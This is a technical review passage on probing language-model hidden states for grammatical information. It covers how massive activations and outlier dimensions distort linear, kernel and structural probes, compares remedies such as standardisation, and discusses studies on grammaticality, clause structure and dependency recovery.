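Logistic regression is the usual choice when each token has one of two labels. It adds up the hidden state's dimensions with learned weights and turns the sum into a probability:

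$$P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Most researchers also apply regularisation, a penalty on large weights such as $\lambda\|w\|^2$.

The difference-of-means probe needs no iterative training. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used it to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. It averages the hidden states in each class and uses the difference between the two averages as its weights:

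$$\theta=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad \text{predict label 1 if } \theta^\top(h-m)>0.$$

Here $m$ is a mean that researchers first subtract to centre the data. Li and Kim subtract the average hidden state of the same token, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the token.

The structural probe predicts distances instead of labels. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes

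$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$$

as close as possible to that number. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used this version on 13 models, with a $B$ that reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers.

These three probes are linear, in that they use the hidden state only through weighted sums (the structural probe then squares them). The simplest non-linear alternative is a network with one hidden layer,

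$$P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma\big(v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+c)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Another is a kernel probe, which keeps the matrix $B$ but measures distance in a non-linear way. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, got their best results with a radial basis function, or RBF:

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2=2-2\exp\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

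where $s$ sets how quickly the distance levels off.

### What a single spike token can do

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 tokens, one dimension has a value of 2,557 at the first token and varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 at the other 999. These values are based on measurements that Sun and colleagues made in LLaMA2-7B. If ordinary tokens with label 1 are 0.5 higher in this dimension than those with label 0, the difference is 1.7 standard deviations, which is a strong cue to the label.

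To turn the 0.5 into a difference of 2 in the weighted sum, logistic regression needs a weight of 4. At the spike token, the same weight adds 10,228. If that token has label 0, its loss is about 10,228, which averages to 10.2 over the 1,000 tokens, whereas guessing costs only 0.69 per token. Training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, and the probe loses the cue. If the spike token has label 1, the weight costs nothing there and the probe can keep it. The label of one token can thus decide whether the probe uses the dimension at all. (The probe could cancel the spike with a large weight on the model's other massive dimension, but this would add noise at every ordinary token.)

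The difference-of-means probe can fail even more completely. Suppose each class has 500 tokens, and the spike token belongs to class 1 and raises that class's average in the massive dimension by 5.1. Suppose the class averages also differ by 0.05 in each of the other 4,095 dimensions. Together, those dimensions add 5.1 to the score of a typical class 1 token and subtract 5.1 from the score of a typical class 0 token. But the massive dimension subtracts about 13.1 from the score of every ordinary token, because ordinary tokens in both classes lie below the midpoint between the two averages in that dimension. So the probe assigns label 0 to typical tokens of both classes.

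Li and Kim mostly avoid this because they read the last layer, after late blocks have usually cancelled the massive activations. A middle layer would be riskier because they take the hidden state of each sentence's final punctuation mark, and in LLaMA2-7B the first period of a text is a spike token.

In a structural probe, the spike token differs from any other token by about 2,557 in the massive dimension. If the matching column of $B$ has a length of 0.01, the predicted squared distance is about 654, while most distances in a dependency tree are in single digits. Reducing the prediction to 5 requires a column shorter than 0.0009, which makes the dimension useless for ordinary tokens.

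The RBF probe limits the error, because its squared distance can't exceed 2. But White and colleagues point out that its gradient, which training uses to adjust $B$, goes to zero at large distances. A spike token could therefore end up at the maximum distance from every other word, and training would barely correct it. A ReLU network has no upper limit and passes the spike on at full strength.

Regularisation also causes a problem, even without a spike token. Suppose two dimensions carry the same cue, but one varies 100 times as much as the other. The larger one needs a weight 100 times smaller to have the same effect, so its penalty is 10,000 times smaller, and the probe will rely on it almost entirely. A probe may therefore rely heavily on an outlier dimension because of its scale rather than because it carries extra information.

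### Cosine similarity and principal components

Extreme values also distort two common ways of comparing hidden states without training a probe. Cosine similarity measures how closely two hidden states point in the same direction, and each dimension contributes one term to it:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_iv_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 99.6% of the average similarity. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension contributed 88.4%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution from a single dimension was 3.1%.

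A large constant could produce such shares without affecting which pairs are more similar than others. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension and checked how well the new similarities matched the old ones. In BERT's layer 11, the remaining dimensions explained only 4.6% of the variation in the original similarities. In GPT-2's last layer, they still explained 81.9% with one dimension removed, but only 23.2% with three removed. The removed dimensions therefore vary between tokens, and much of that variation separates periods and the first position from everything else, as one would expect of massive activations.

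Principal component analysis finds the direction in which hidden states vary most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Researchers often keep only the first few components before they train a probe. If the spike token in the example also has its second massive value of −1,507, its two massive values contribute about 8,800 to the total variance, while the other 4,094 dimensions contribute about 370. The first component then accounts for 96% of the variance and mostly separates one token from the other 999. A researcher who kept just enough components to cover 90% of the variance would keep only that one.

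The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues predicts this pattern, and their measurements agree with it. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the start token's hidden state had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy of the singular values.

### Standardising and its alternatives

The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is about 81, almost entirely because of one token. Standardising shrinks the spike from 2,557 to 31.6, but it also shrinks the useful difference between ordinary tokens from 0.5 to 0.006. In a dimension without a spike, that difference would have become 1.7. To use the difference, the probe therefore needs a weight about 270 times as large as it would without the spike, which makes the penalty on that weight about 73,000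 times as high.

In general, if a share $p$ of the tokens has a massive activation of size $M$ and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is

$$\mathrm{SD}\approx M\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Short texts make the problem worse because each one has its own first token. With separate 20-token sentences, $p$ is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 557, so the difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.0009.

Standardising still often works well, because it stops the spike from dominating and nearly erases only a few dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested four ways of correcting cosine similarity against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best, improving the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary enormously. Removing the top principal components worked in many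 layers, but the result depended heavily on how many they removed. Comparing the ranks of the values also helped, though often less than standardising.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* uses linear probes to predict the next token from each layer's hidden states, without rescaling those states. It compares two Qwen models, one of which has a gate on its attention output that suppresses massive activations. In layers 8 to 28 of the ungated model, where massive activations occur, the probes did worse than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary.

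Standardising the values removed most of the gap between the linear and non-linear probes. It added no information, since a linear probe can make the same predictions from the raw values. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, but it vanished when the first token was left out. Slower and longer training also closed most of it.

Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every dimension. In the 1,000-token example, the loss curves about 73,000 times more sharply along the massive dimension's weight than along an ordinary dimension's. A step small enough for the massive dimension is far too small for the ordinary ones, so training stops before the probe has learned much from them.

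The table compares several remedies on the same example. For RMSNorm, it includes the spike token's second massive value and leaves out the learned weights.

| Treatment | Difference of 0.5 between ordinary tokens becomes | Value of 2,557 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2,557 |
| Standardising | 0.006 | 31.6 |
| Dropping the spike token, then standardising | 1.7 | – |
| Subtracting the median and dividing by the distance between the quartiles | 1.2 | About 6,300 |
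| RMSNorm | 1.7 | 55 |
| RMSNorm, then standardising | 0.8 | 27 |

Dropping spike tokens is the cleanest solution when the research question is about ordinary tokens. Researchers should identify spike tokens by their activation values, since not all of them are first tokens. Dropping them does the most harm to probes for sentence boundaries, which may need them.

Scaling by the median and quartiles preserves differences between ordinary values because one extreme value barely moves these statistics. But the extreme value then becomes even larger relative to everything else, so this method also requires capping extreme values or dropping the token.

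RMSNorm is useful because it gives the probe roughly the same input that the model's next block receives. But it makes all spike tokens nearly identical, so a probe can read little about them beyond the fact that they are spike tokens. It also discards the hidden state's magnitude.

For many properties, discarding the hidden state's length seems to hurt probes only slightly. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on hidden states rescaled to length 1 did nearly as well as probes on the raw states, while probes given only the length performed near chance.

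### What a non-linear probe adds

A linear probe can detect that a value is high, but not that it is either very high or very low. Suppose the label is 1 when a dimension's value $x$ is below −1 or above 1, and 0 otherwise. No single weight and threshold can separate the two labels, but a network with two hidden units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$, which is positive only when the label is 1.

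A network can also combine dimensions. Suppose one dimension is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and another is +1 for a singular verb and −1 for a plural one. Whether the subject and verb agree depends on the product of the two values, which a weighted sum can't represent. Four ReLU units can represent it, because $|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|$ is 2 when the subject and verb agree and −2 when they don't.

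Some information also lies along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text of fixed width. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as positions along curves, which span a few directions of its hidden states. On a circle, for example, a linear probe can separate one arc from the rest, but only a non-linear probe, such as a small network, can separate two opposite arcs together from the rest. A linear probe can still read some curved information. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model arranges its estimates so that a linear boundary separates breaking the line from continuing it.

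### Why a gain over a linear probe is weak evidence

A non-linear probe may do better than a linear one because it is larger and has learned the task itself, as Chen and Chin warn, so its better performance doesn't prove that the model represents grammatical structure non-linearly. White and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation by using kernel probes with exactly as many learned parameters as the linear structural probe, because a comparison with a much larger neural network would be unfair.

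White and colleagues tested multilingual BERT in six languages and measured the share of dependency links that each probe recovered. The radial basis function (RBF) probe beat the linear one in all six, by 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. In English, the score rose from 58.0% to 62.8%. A polynomial kernel helped in only two languages, and a sigmoid kernel hurt in all six, so non-linearity alone does not explain the gain. They suggest that the RBF works well because it resembles BERT's attention calculation.

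The results were less favourable on another measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words, which rose in three languages and fell in the other three. White and colleagues explain that the RBF probe concentrates on words that are close together in the tree. Since many dependency links join neighbouring words, some of the probe's advantage could come from detecting which words are next to each other. They did not test a probe given only the words' positions.

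The gain from a non-linear probe can also be small. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) could not reproduce the original kernel probes and designed simpler ones. In the last layer of BERT, their RBF probe recovered 69.7% of links and the linear probe 66.7%. In the larger BERT model, the figures were 60.8% and 60.1%. Their printed RBF formula turns each word into a single number, so the distances can only link the words in one unbranched chain. Either their code differs from the formula or the probe is a very odd choice for trees, so the result is weak evidence about non-linear structure.

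Position alone can produce a much larger gain. Suppose every sentence has nine words, the label applies to words 4 to 6, and one dimension increases steadily with position. A linear probe on this dimension can only choose a cut-off, so it gets at most 67% right, the same as never predicting the label. A small network can learn both a lower and an upper limit and reach 100%, a gain of 33 points.

A kernel or network that limits extreme inputs may also outperform a linear probe only because the scale of the inputs made the linear probe train poorly, as in the Qwen experiment. For a fair comparison, both probes need the same rescaled inputs and enough training to converge.

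### Testing the extreme dimensions alone

A subset test can show whether extreme dimensions carry the information that a probe finds. The researcher selects the $k$ extreme dimensions on training data and trains separate probes on four sets of inputs:

- the $k$ extreme dimensions
- $k$ dimensions chosen at random
- all dimensions except the extreme ones
- all dimensions except $k$ random ones

The second and fourth probes need many repetitions because their results depend on which dimensions are randomly chosen. If a probe trained on the extreme dimensions is more accurate than probes trained on nearly all the random sets, the extreme dimensions hold more information about the label than dimensions usually do. If accuracy also stays the same when the extreme dimensions are removed, the remaining dimensions hold the same information. A larger drop than removing any of the random sets causes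 would suggest that they don't. Each probe needs to be trained from scratch, because zeroing the inputs to an already trained probe also removes constants that it relies on.

The result also depends on which tokens the data include. A probe given only LLaMA2-7B's two massive dimensions can easily recognise a spike token, and so can tell that the token is in the first position or is the first period. Running the test with and without spike tokens separates this ability from whatever the dimensions encode in other tokens.

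Rudman and colleagues ran the strictest version, with $k=1$, testing every dimension of each fine-tuned model separately. Accuracy rose strongly with variance. Averaged over five tasks, the highest-variance dimension reached 80.1% in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, compared with 85.4% for the full model. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 75.0% and 84.7%.

Their method may exaggerate the link with variance. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.5 around the mean, whatever the dimension's scale. GPT-2's top dimension has a standard deviation of about 59, so these steps are very fine for it. For a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.3, the first threshold on either side of the mean is 1.7 standard deviations away. Low-variance dimensions therefore had fewer useful thresholds.

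Random controls also work for interventions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that character counts in Llama-3.1-8B follow a helix-like curve. Removing the curve's three leading principal directions at layer 5 sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. But three random directions usually contain very little of the hidden states' variance, so a stricter control would remove directions with as much variance as the ones under test.

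### Predicting from extreme values without their dimensions

In an informal experiment, a researcher tested whether extreme values are informative even without knowing which dimensions they come from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 200 sentences for each combination of ten subjects, such as computer science, and twelve attributes, such as a language, a tone or all upper case. The researcher ran them through three sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. For each combination $c$ and layer $\ell$, the researcher pooled the values from all dimensions and estimated their distribution $p_{c,\ell}$. Each test sentence then went to the combination with the highest score,

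$$LL(c)=\sum_\ell\sum_i\log\big(p_{c,\ell}(h_{\ell,i})+\epsilon\big).$$

A second version used only the values in small secondary peaks on either side of the main distribution, and averaged their log-probabilities instead of adding them. These were often only tens of the many hundreds of values at a layer. In the three GPT-2 models and Pythia-1B, this version did slightly better than the one that used all values. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes.

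In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the tails-only version failed almost entirely, for unknown reasons. The scoring rule may have contributed, since it gave the minimum score to any layer with three or fewer tail values.

Japanese was the easiest category to recognise, and Spanish and upper-case text were also fairly easy. Scores for subjects were much lower, many between 0.2 and 0.35. The tail values include far more than massive activations, so the result doesn't show that massive activations encode language or topic.

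The experiment did not control for token position or sentence length. Japanese and upper-case text usually split into more tokens in these models, and length can affect the extreme values. If the researcher averaged the hidden states over each sentence, a value of 3,000 at the first token would add 150 to the average in a 20-token sentence and 75 in a 40-token sentence. If the values came from the last token, its position would equal the sentence's length. Repeating the test on sentences with equal numbers of tokens, excluding the first token, would show how much of the result depends on length.

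## What grammatical information do probes find, and is it in the extreme dimensions?

Probes can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and they detect differences in clause structure and word order. It's unclear whether any of this information is in massive activations or outlier dimensions, because researchers have nearly always given the probe the whole hidden state. We found no direct test, but a few indirect results suggest that models can represent grammar without the extreme dimensions.

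### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Much of this work uses BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are almost the same, but only one is grammatical, as in "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The usual test is whether a language model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

Li and Kim looked for the same distinction in the hidden states. They fitted their difference-of-means probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, using the last layer's hidden state at each sentence's final punctuation mark. They then tested the probe on BLiMP, counting it as successful on a set if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets with Pythia-14M, the smallest of their 25 models,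 and on 94.0% with Qwen3-14B.

The grammatical signal is widespread but not strong. In five of the best models, successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English sentences (guessing gives 50%). Li and Kim also used the probe's scores to pick the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair. This was up to 13.4 points less accurate than using the model's own probabilities in small models, and up to 6.9 points more accurate in larger ones.

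One of their controls tested probes at the token just before the grammatical error, such as "dogs" in "These dogs likes to jump". There, the probes scored within 3 points of the shuffled-label probes, but at the error itself ("likes") they succeeded in all 25 models. If earlier words or the token's position had revealed the label, the probes should already have succeeded one token earlier. The control doesn't cover the final punctuation mark, whose position depends on the length of the sentence.

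The probes also work on kinds of error they were not trained on. Li and Kim trained probes on one BLiMP set and tested them on the others. Leaving out tests on the same kind of error lowered the share of successful tests at the final punctuation mark by only 2.2 points. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher when the training and test sets had the same kind of error, so the hidden states seem to hold both a general signal and some more specific ones.

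In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different probe and different training data. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained a logistic regression to separate the originals from the damaged copies, using the last token's hidden state at the best layer of each of six base models, with each dimension standardised. On BLiMP, this probe identified the grammatical sentence in 80% to 88% of pairs, while comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences identified it in 75% to 80%.

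Sentence length is unlikely to explain this. Insertions lengthen a sentence, deletions shorten it and shuffling leaves the number of words unchanged, so length is of little use to a linear probe during training. In all six models, however, the probe did worse than the model's probabilities on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out repeated words.

### Is the probe reading grammar or probability?

Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so a probe might succeed by detecting the probability a model assigns to a sentence. Li and Kim tested this by training probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical and do badly on ordinary sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model and rose by 6.12 points in one.

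This is good evidence against total probability as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a more local cue. A sentence's total probability depends heavily on its length and how rare its words are, so the probe could still be detecting that one particular word was unexpected in its context.

Li and Kim also checked whether the probe detects oddness in general. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost only 1.06 points on average when tested on implausible ones. In a further test, they computed a direction $\phi$ for properties such as truth and plausibility, and removed it from the grammar direction $\theta$:

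$$\theta_\phi=\theta-\frac{\theta^\top\phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi.$$

Accuracy hardly changed when only the part perpendicular to $\phi$ remained. When $\phi$ was instead the average direction from other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the method can remove a signal when one is present.

Wang and colleagues compared the grammar probe's scores with length-adjusted sentence probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and at most 0.47 on the two other English test sets. The probe was also worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. However, another linear probe could predict a sentence's probability from the last token's hidden state, explaining 51% to 68% of the variation. The hidden state therefore contains information about both grammar and probability, and the grammar probe mostly uses something other than probability.

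### Clause structure and the extra "to"

Chen and Chin looked for differences in clause structure that their structural probe had not learned from its training labels. They trained the probe on ordinary dependency trees for 13 models, then measured distances in 1,000 sets of three questions. In these questions, the verb after "she" determines what kind of clause follows.

| Clause type | Example | Words from subject to verb | Subject–verb distance | "What"–subject distance |
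|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | What did she see him eat? | 1 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Infinitival | What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | Larger in all 13 models | Larger in 10 models |
| Finite | What did she think he ate? | 1 | Smaller in all 13 models | Larger in all 13 models |

The "subject" here is "him" or "he", and the "verb" is "eat" or "ate". In Chen and Chin's intended parse, one dependency link joins them in every condition, so a probe that recovered only dependency distance should show no difference between conditions. The measured differences were mostly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a baseline distance of 2 to 3.

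Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, which in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program are stretches of structure that the grammar completes as units. A phase boundary separates "him" from "eat" in the infinitival question and "he" from "ate" in the finite question, but in the finite question a larger phase contains both words. They propose that sharing a completed phase brings two words together in the hidden states more than the boundary pushes them apart.

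Each half of the pattern also has a possible surface explanation. The infinitival clause has an extra word, "to", between the subject and the verb, which could increase the distance regardless of grammar. The finite clause has no extra word, but it has "he" instead of "him" and a verb in the past tense. Chen and Chin first ruled out differences in the meaning of the main verb by using "expect" with both clause types ("What did she expect he ate?"). The infinitival distance was still larger in all 13 models, but the extra "to" could still explain the difference.

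### Swapping the verb's activations

To deal with "to", they changed the model's internal representation of the main verb and left the words alone. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a finite question and save the hidden state at "think" in an early layer.
2. Run it on the matching infinitival question, and overwrite the hidden state at "expect" with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers continue as usual, and measure both distances again.

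The second question still contains "him to eat", so the length of the clause and the form of its words can't explain a change in the distances. If the probe tracks phases, the swap should increase the distance from "what" to "him" and reduce the distance from "him" to "eat". Swapping in the other direction should reverse both effects.

The "what"–subject distance changed as predicted in both directions in 11 of the 13 models, and the subject–verb distance did so in 10. All four predictions held in only 8 models. The changes were typically 0.2 to 0.6. Swaps between two verbs of the same class had smaller effects with no consistent sign. In Qwen3-4B, the subject–verb distance grew by 0.35, though it was predicted to shrink, and Chen and Chin suspect that this model's original result came from surface cues. They judged each model by the largest significant change in a band of up to three layers,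 a fairly generous rule.

The swap shows that the main verb affects how the model represents the clause after it, but it is weaker evidence about phases. All 13 models process text from left to right, and every question starts with "What", so each model's hidden state for "What" is identical in all 3,000 questions. Any change in the distance between "what" and the subject must therefore come from the subject's hidden state alone. The model also hasn't processed "to eat" when it reaches "him", so the difference there between the bare and infinitival questions can only reflect what the model predicts after "see" or "expect".

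Dependency structure may also explain part of the subject–verb result. Chen and Chin mention that, on one analysis, "him" depends on "expect" instead of "eat". Two links would then separate "him" from "eat", but only one would separate "he" from "ate", so an ordinary dependency probe would place the finite pair closer together. Chen and Chin checked the distances with an automatic parser and argue that its scheme matches the probe's training data on the relevant links. The dependency explanation also fails for the "what"–subject pair, because it predicts a shorter distance in the finite case, the opposite of the result found in the models.

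### Greek word order

Greek marks subjects and objects with case endings, so the verb can come before or after its subject without changing who did what. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) built pairs of sentences with the same words and meaning that differed in whether the subject or the verb came first inside a relative clause. They ran 128 such sentences through Llama-Krikri-8B, a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a logistic regression to identify the order.

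Before the relative clause began, the probe performed at chance at every layer. After that point, it did better than chance from the early layers onwards, peaking in the middle layers and declining towards chance at the end. The pattern was the same for a set of 1,024 sentences and for two related models.

The result before the clause is useful only as a check for errors. The two sentences of a pair are identical up to that point, and the model can't look ahead, so their hidden states are identical too. Differences in vocabulary can't explain the result after the clause, but that result doesn't show that the model represents an abstract clause type, since the probe could succeed by detecting whether a noun or a verb came first.

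This is also the study where extreme values might matter most. The probe received only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the hidden states at each layer. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and a single large entry can dominate it. For example, 4,096 values with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a kurtosis of 3, and adding one value of 10 raises it to about 590. If Zacharopoulos and colleagues pooled the values of all dimensions before computing kurtosis, outlier dimensions largely determined one of the probe's four inputs. Repeating the analysis without those dimensions would show whether they matter.

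Zacharopoulos and colleagues also trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers. It labelled nearly every sentence there as subject-first, including 99.3% of the verb-first sentences and 98.0% of the subject-first ones. They interpret the errors on verb-first sentences as late layers recoding sentences towards the standard order, but a change in the overall size of the statistics between layers could also produce this result. Their better evidence is that the probe ranked the sentences in the wrong order more often than chance, and that its weights changed sign around layer 22.

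### Long distances and deep nesting

Structural probes are clearly worse at recovering dependencies between words that are far apart. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained a standard structural probe and a second probe that also predicted the direction and type of each dependency. They trained both on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then checked which true dependencies the probes recovered in ordinary English text and in 80,000 artificial sentences.

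Accuracy fell as the number of words between the two ends of a dependency grew. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for dependencies deeper in the tree, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than distances between the raw hidden states. The predictability of the words had little effect.

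In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". They made more mistakes when the two nouns agreed in number, as here, because either could then be the subject of the verb. Sentences with one clause nested inside another help to separate distance from depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are the deepest but also the closest together. The probes recovered this pair best, so distance seems to matter more than depth when the two conflict.

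We would expect this pattern from a probe that has partly learned to link neighbouring words. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most dependencies in the probe's training data join adjacent words, but also that the language model itself may represent distant links less well. The experiment can't separate these two causes. The probes still recovered far more dependencies than a baseline that used only word distance, so linking neighbouring words doesn't explain everything they found.

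### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

If probes reveal the grammatical knowledge that a model uses, models with better probe scores should handle grammar better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The study trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, scored them on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and used the scores to predict how often the model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

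Probe scores had almost no relationship with BLiMP accuracy. The standard structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy ($p = 0.12$), and the score of a probe that predicts which word each word depends on accounted for none. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to showed a significant link, and only for two of the three probes.

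Agarwal and colleagues doubt even that link because of a control, a fourth probe trained to recover distances between context-free word vectors. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, so that the probe would learn word meaning and not sentence structure. Its score still significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, an occasional strong correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on what the probe found.

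Part of the problem may be that the models' BLiMP scores are too similar for a comparison between models to be informative. But the gap also appeared within individual models. On 59 of the 67 BLiMP sets, fewer than five models had significantly better parses for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also picked four difficult sets and checked whether the probe found the one link that seemed necessary, such as the link from subject to verb. On three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases. Two unrelated tests that were each right 60% of the time would agree in 52% of cases.

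A high parsing score is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do. But these results don't show that the models lack syntactic representations, since a model may choose between "licked themselves" and "licked itself" without using a full dependency tree.

### Are the extreme dimensions involved?

None of these studies compares its results with massive activations or outlier dimensions, and most could not, because they didn't test individual dimensions.

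| Study | What it tested | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | Whole hidden state | Last |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole hidden state, and small sets of dimensions | Best layer for the whole state; all layers for the sets |
| Chen and Chin | Whole hidden state, reduced to 64 numbers | Each layer separately |
| Zacharopoulos and colleagues | Four summary statistics | Each layer separately |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Whole hidden state | Layer 16 |
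| Agarwal and colleagues | Whole hidden state minus the word's embedding | Best layer |

Probes trained on small sets of dimensions provide some indirect evidence about whether grammatical information is in the extreme dimensions. Wang and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one list and used a penalty that forces most of a probe's weights to zero. They kept as few as 0.01% of the entries (4 to 16, depending on the model), and a probe trained on these still worked well on BLiMP. Probes trained on equally small random sets did worse but still found some of the signal.

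Random sets this small rarely contain an outlier dimension. Even if the 12 outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found in the last layer of Llama 3 8B were outliers at every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, a random set of 14 entries would include one only about 4% of the time. Some information about grammaticality must therefore lie in ordinary dimensions. The extreme dimensions might still hold more of it than the others. The best entries were most concentrated in the last layer, but Wang and colleagues did not check whether any were outlier dimensions. They also describe standardising the inputs for their main probe but not for this selection step. Without standardisation, the penalty would favour dimensions with large values.

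The closest thing to a direct test comes from Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They studied single hidden-state dimensions in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 BLiMP sets, they took the absolute value of every dimension at the last token and compared its average over grammatical sentences, $m_1$, with its average over ungrammatical ones, $m_0$:

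$$t=\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_0^2/n_0}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of sentences. They kept the 1% of dimensions with the highest $t$ across all layers, which is 1,310 out of 131,072 in Mistral-7B.

Repeating the selection on two separate halves of a set gave 63% to 95% of the same dimensions. To test whether the method was just choosing outliers, the selection was run again on only grammatical sentences, with half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". The overlap dropped to 1.03%, close to the 1% expected by chance.

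This control shows that a dimension isn't chosen just for being large. The formula already makes that unlikely, since multiplying a dimension by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally and leaves $t$ unchanged. But the control can't rule out outliers among the chosen dimensions, because an outlier dimension that was reliably a little higher in grammatical sentences would be chosen with real labels and not with random ones. Comparing the list of chosen dimensions with the list of outlier dimensions would show whether they overlap. If being an outlier had nothing to do with grammar, a selection of 1% should include on average about 0.3 of the 28 outlier dimensions in Mistral-7B's last layer, so even three or four would be notable.

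Kryvosheieva and colleagues also set the chosen dimensions to zero and measured BLiMP accuracy on the other half of the pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, with losses ranging from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B. Zeroing random dimensions lowered it by an average of 1.7 points. Replacing dimensions with their averages is a better test than zeroing, and it also lowered accuracy more for the chosen dimensions than for random ones. An even better control would use random dimensions with values of similar size.

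Many of these dimensions respond to more than one kind of agreement. Pairs of BLiMP sets on different kinds of agreement, such as subject–verb and determiner–noun, shared 15% to 23% of their dimensions on average, compared with 6% to 8% for an agreement set and an unrelated one. But replacing a noun or verb with another grammatical one also selected 13% of the same dimensions, so some may respond to changes in wording as well as grammar.

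Extreme values may also have affected the structural probes without being noticed. In Llama-2-7B, the first period of a text is a spike token at layer 16. If Diego-Simón and colleagues ran sentences one at a time and kept the punctuation, most of their training sentences contained a spike token. Qwen models have no start token, so "What" is probably a spike token in six of Chen and Chin's models. Its hidden state is the same in all three questions, so it can't create a difference between them by itself, but it could magnify a small change in the subject.

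### Negative values in the feed-forward block

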